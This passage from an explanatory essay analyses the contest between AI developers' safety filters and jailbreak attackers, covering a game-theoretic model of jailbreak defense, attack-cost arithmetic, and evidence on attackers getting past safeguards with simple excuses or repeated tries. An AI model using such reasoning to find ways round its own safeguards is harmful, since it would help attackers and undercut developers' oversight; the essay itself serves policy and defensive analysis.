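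The benefit depends on defenders using the time. They can't if the same filters block them, which is why developers try to give verified defenders early access. The benefit also depends on the ability, because the four-to-eight-month estimate describes models in general, and open-weight models may be further behind in some fields and closer in others. AISI adds that the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to release one, and some won't add safeguards.

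Most of the attackers Talos described used closed models even though open-weight ones were freely available. They may have chosen closed models because those were better, or the filters may have caused them too little trouble to make them switch. If the second explanation is right, stricter filters on closed models would send more attackers to open-weight ones. Some would probably stop instead, as many West German motorcycle thieves did when helmet laws made their crime harder. But people who have already built a criminal business around AI seem less likely to give up.

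### What game theory predicts

Researchers have used game theory to try to predict how the contest will end from what each side wants and knows. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker then chooses the next one. A jailbreak is worth +1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both.

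In principle, the defender can work backwards from the end of the conversation and choose the reply that leaves the attacker with the worst options. A reply that looks safe now may be a mistake. For example, if the system steers the user towards a harmless version of the topic instead of refusing, the user may be able to build on that answer in the next message.

There are far too many possible prompts to solve the whole game, so Han and Zhu look for stability around the current conversation. Let v̄ be the average success rate of similar prompts that the attacker could try instead. If the filter has blocked the current prompt, the situation is stable when:

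v̄ ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. If 40 out of 100 similar prompts would work, v̄ is 0.4 and the defender has only been lucky. If one would work, v̄ is 0.01, which may be low enough to count as stable. Han and Zhu propose a program that simulates an attacker's search and blocks promising directions before a real attacker reaches them. In their model, the contest can therefore stabilize, at least around the prompts the program has explored.

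This prediction depends heavily on the payoffs. The attacker faces no penalty for failed attempts, so even when v̄ is 0.01, they can keep trying until they succeed, which takes about 100 tries on average. The defender isn't penalized for blocking legitimate requests either, so their best strategy in the full game is to reject every prompt, which would make the chatbot impossible to sell. The value of a jailbreak is also fixed at 1, which rules out the growth in harm that worries people most.

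Adding costs to the model changes its predictions. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker k, including the risk of a ban, and succeeds with probability p. One success then costs k/p on average, and only people who would gain more than that keep trying. If k is $10 and p is 1%, a success costs $1,000 on average. Suppose the developer can halve p each time it spends another $1 million. The first million raises the average cost of a success to $2,000, and the second raises it to $4,000. A developer that cares about the total damage will stop spending when another million would prevent less than $1 million of harm.

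The cycle levels off at that point if attackers' gains stay the same. But if each new model doubles what every attacker can gain, the developer has to spend another million per model just to keep the same people out, which matches the Red Queen hypothesis from biology. The outcome also depends on whether p can keep falling, because a filter may block too many legitimate users before it becomes strict enough.

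### The case for each side

People who expect the cycle to level off can point to email and the iPhone. Email providers have advantages over spammers, and central updates helped Apple make iPhone jailbreaks rare. A developer that hosts its own model has similar advantages, because it can change its filters for everyone overnight, see every request and ban accounts. Most people who try to jailbreak chatbots are curious or bored and will stop when it becomes tedious. The remaining jailbreaks may become so valuable that, as with iPhone flaws, their owners keep them secret and use them sparingly. Anthropic's latest classifiers need little compute, so developers can probably keep up these defenses. The theorem that some filters must fail doesn't rule out levelling off, because a filter that only a few people can beat may be good enough.

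But the best argument for escalation is that an AI developer makes every jailbreak more valuable when it releases a better model, whereas Google doesn't make spam more dangerous when it improves Gmail. Developers can't take back a harmful answer or update an open-weight model that people have downloaded, just as studios couldn't take back copied films or update old DVD players. CAPTCHAs worked only while people could solve puzzles that software couldn't, and a filter has no such difference to rely on when an engineer and an attacker type the same request. Attackers also need only one capable model with poor safeguards, and FAR.AI found two among the four it tested.

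These arguments apply to different fields and different developers. In biology, where few ordinary users need the forbidden answers, the time experts needed to get past the best safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in half a year. The escalation was clearly helping defenders, although automated search may since have reduced their lead. In hacking, the evidence points to escalating harm. Models' abilities are growing quickly, simple excuses worked for most of the attackers Talos studied, and stricter filters hinder people who repair software.

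Neither field has produced good evidence of levelling off. AISI could provide some by giving the same testers the same questions for several successive models and publishing the hours and computing power they needed. Even if those figures stopped rising, researchers would still have to compare them with what a jailbroken model could do, since a seven-hour jailbreak of a 2028 model may be far more useful to an attacker than a ten-minute jailbreak was in 2024.
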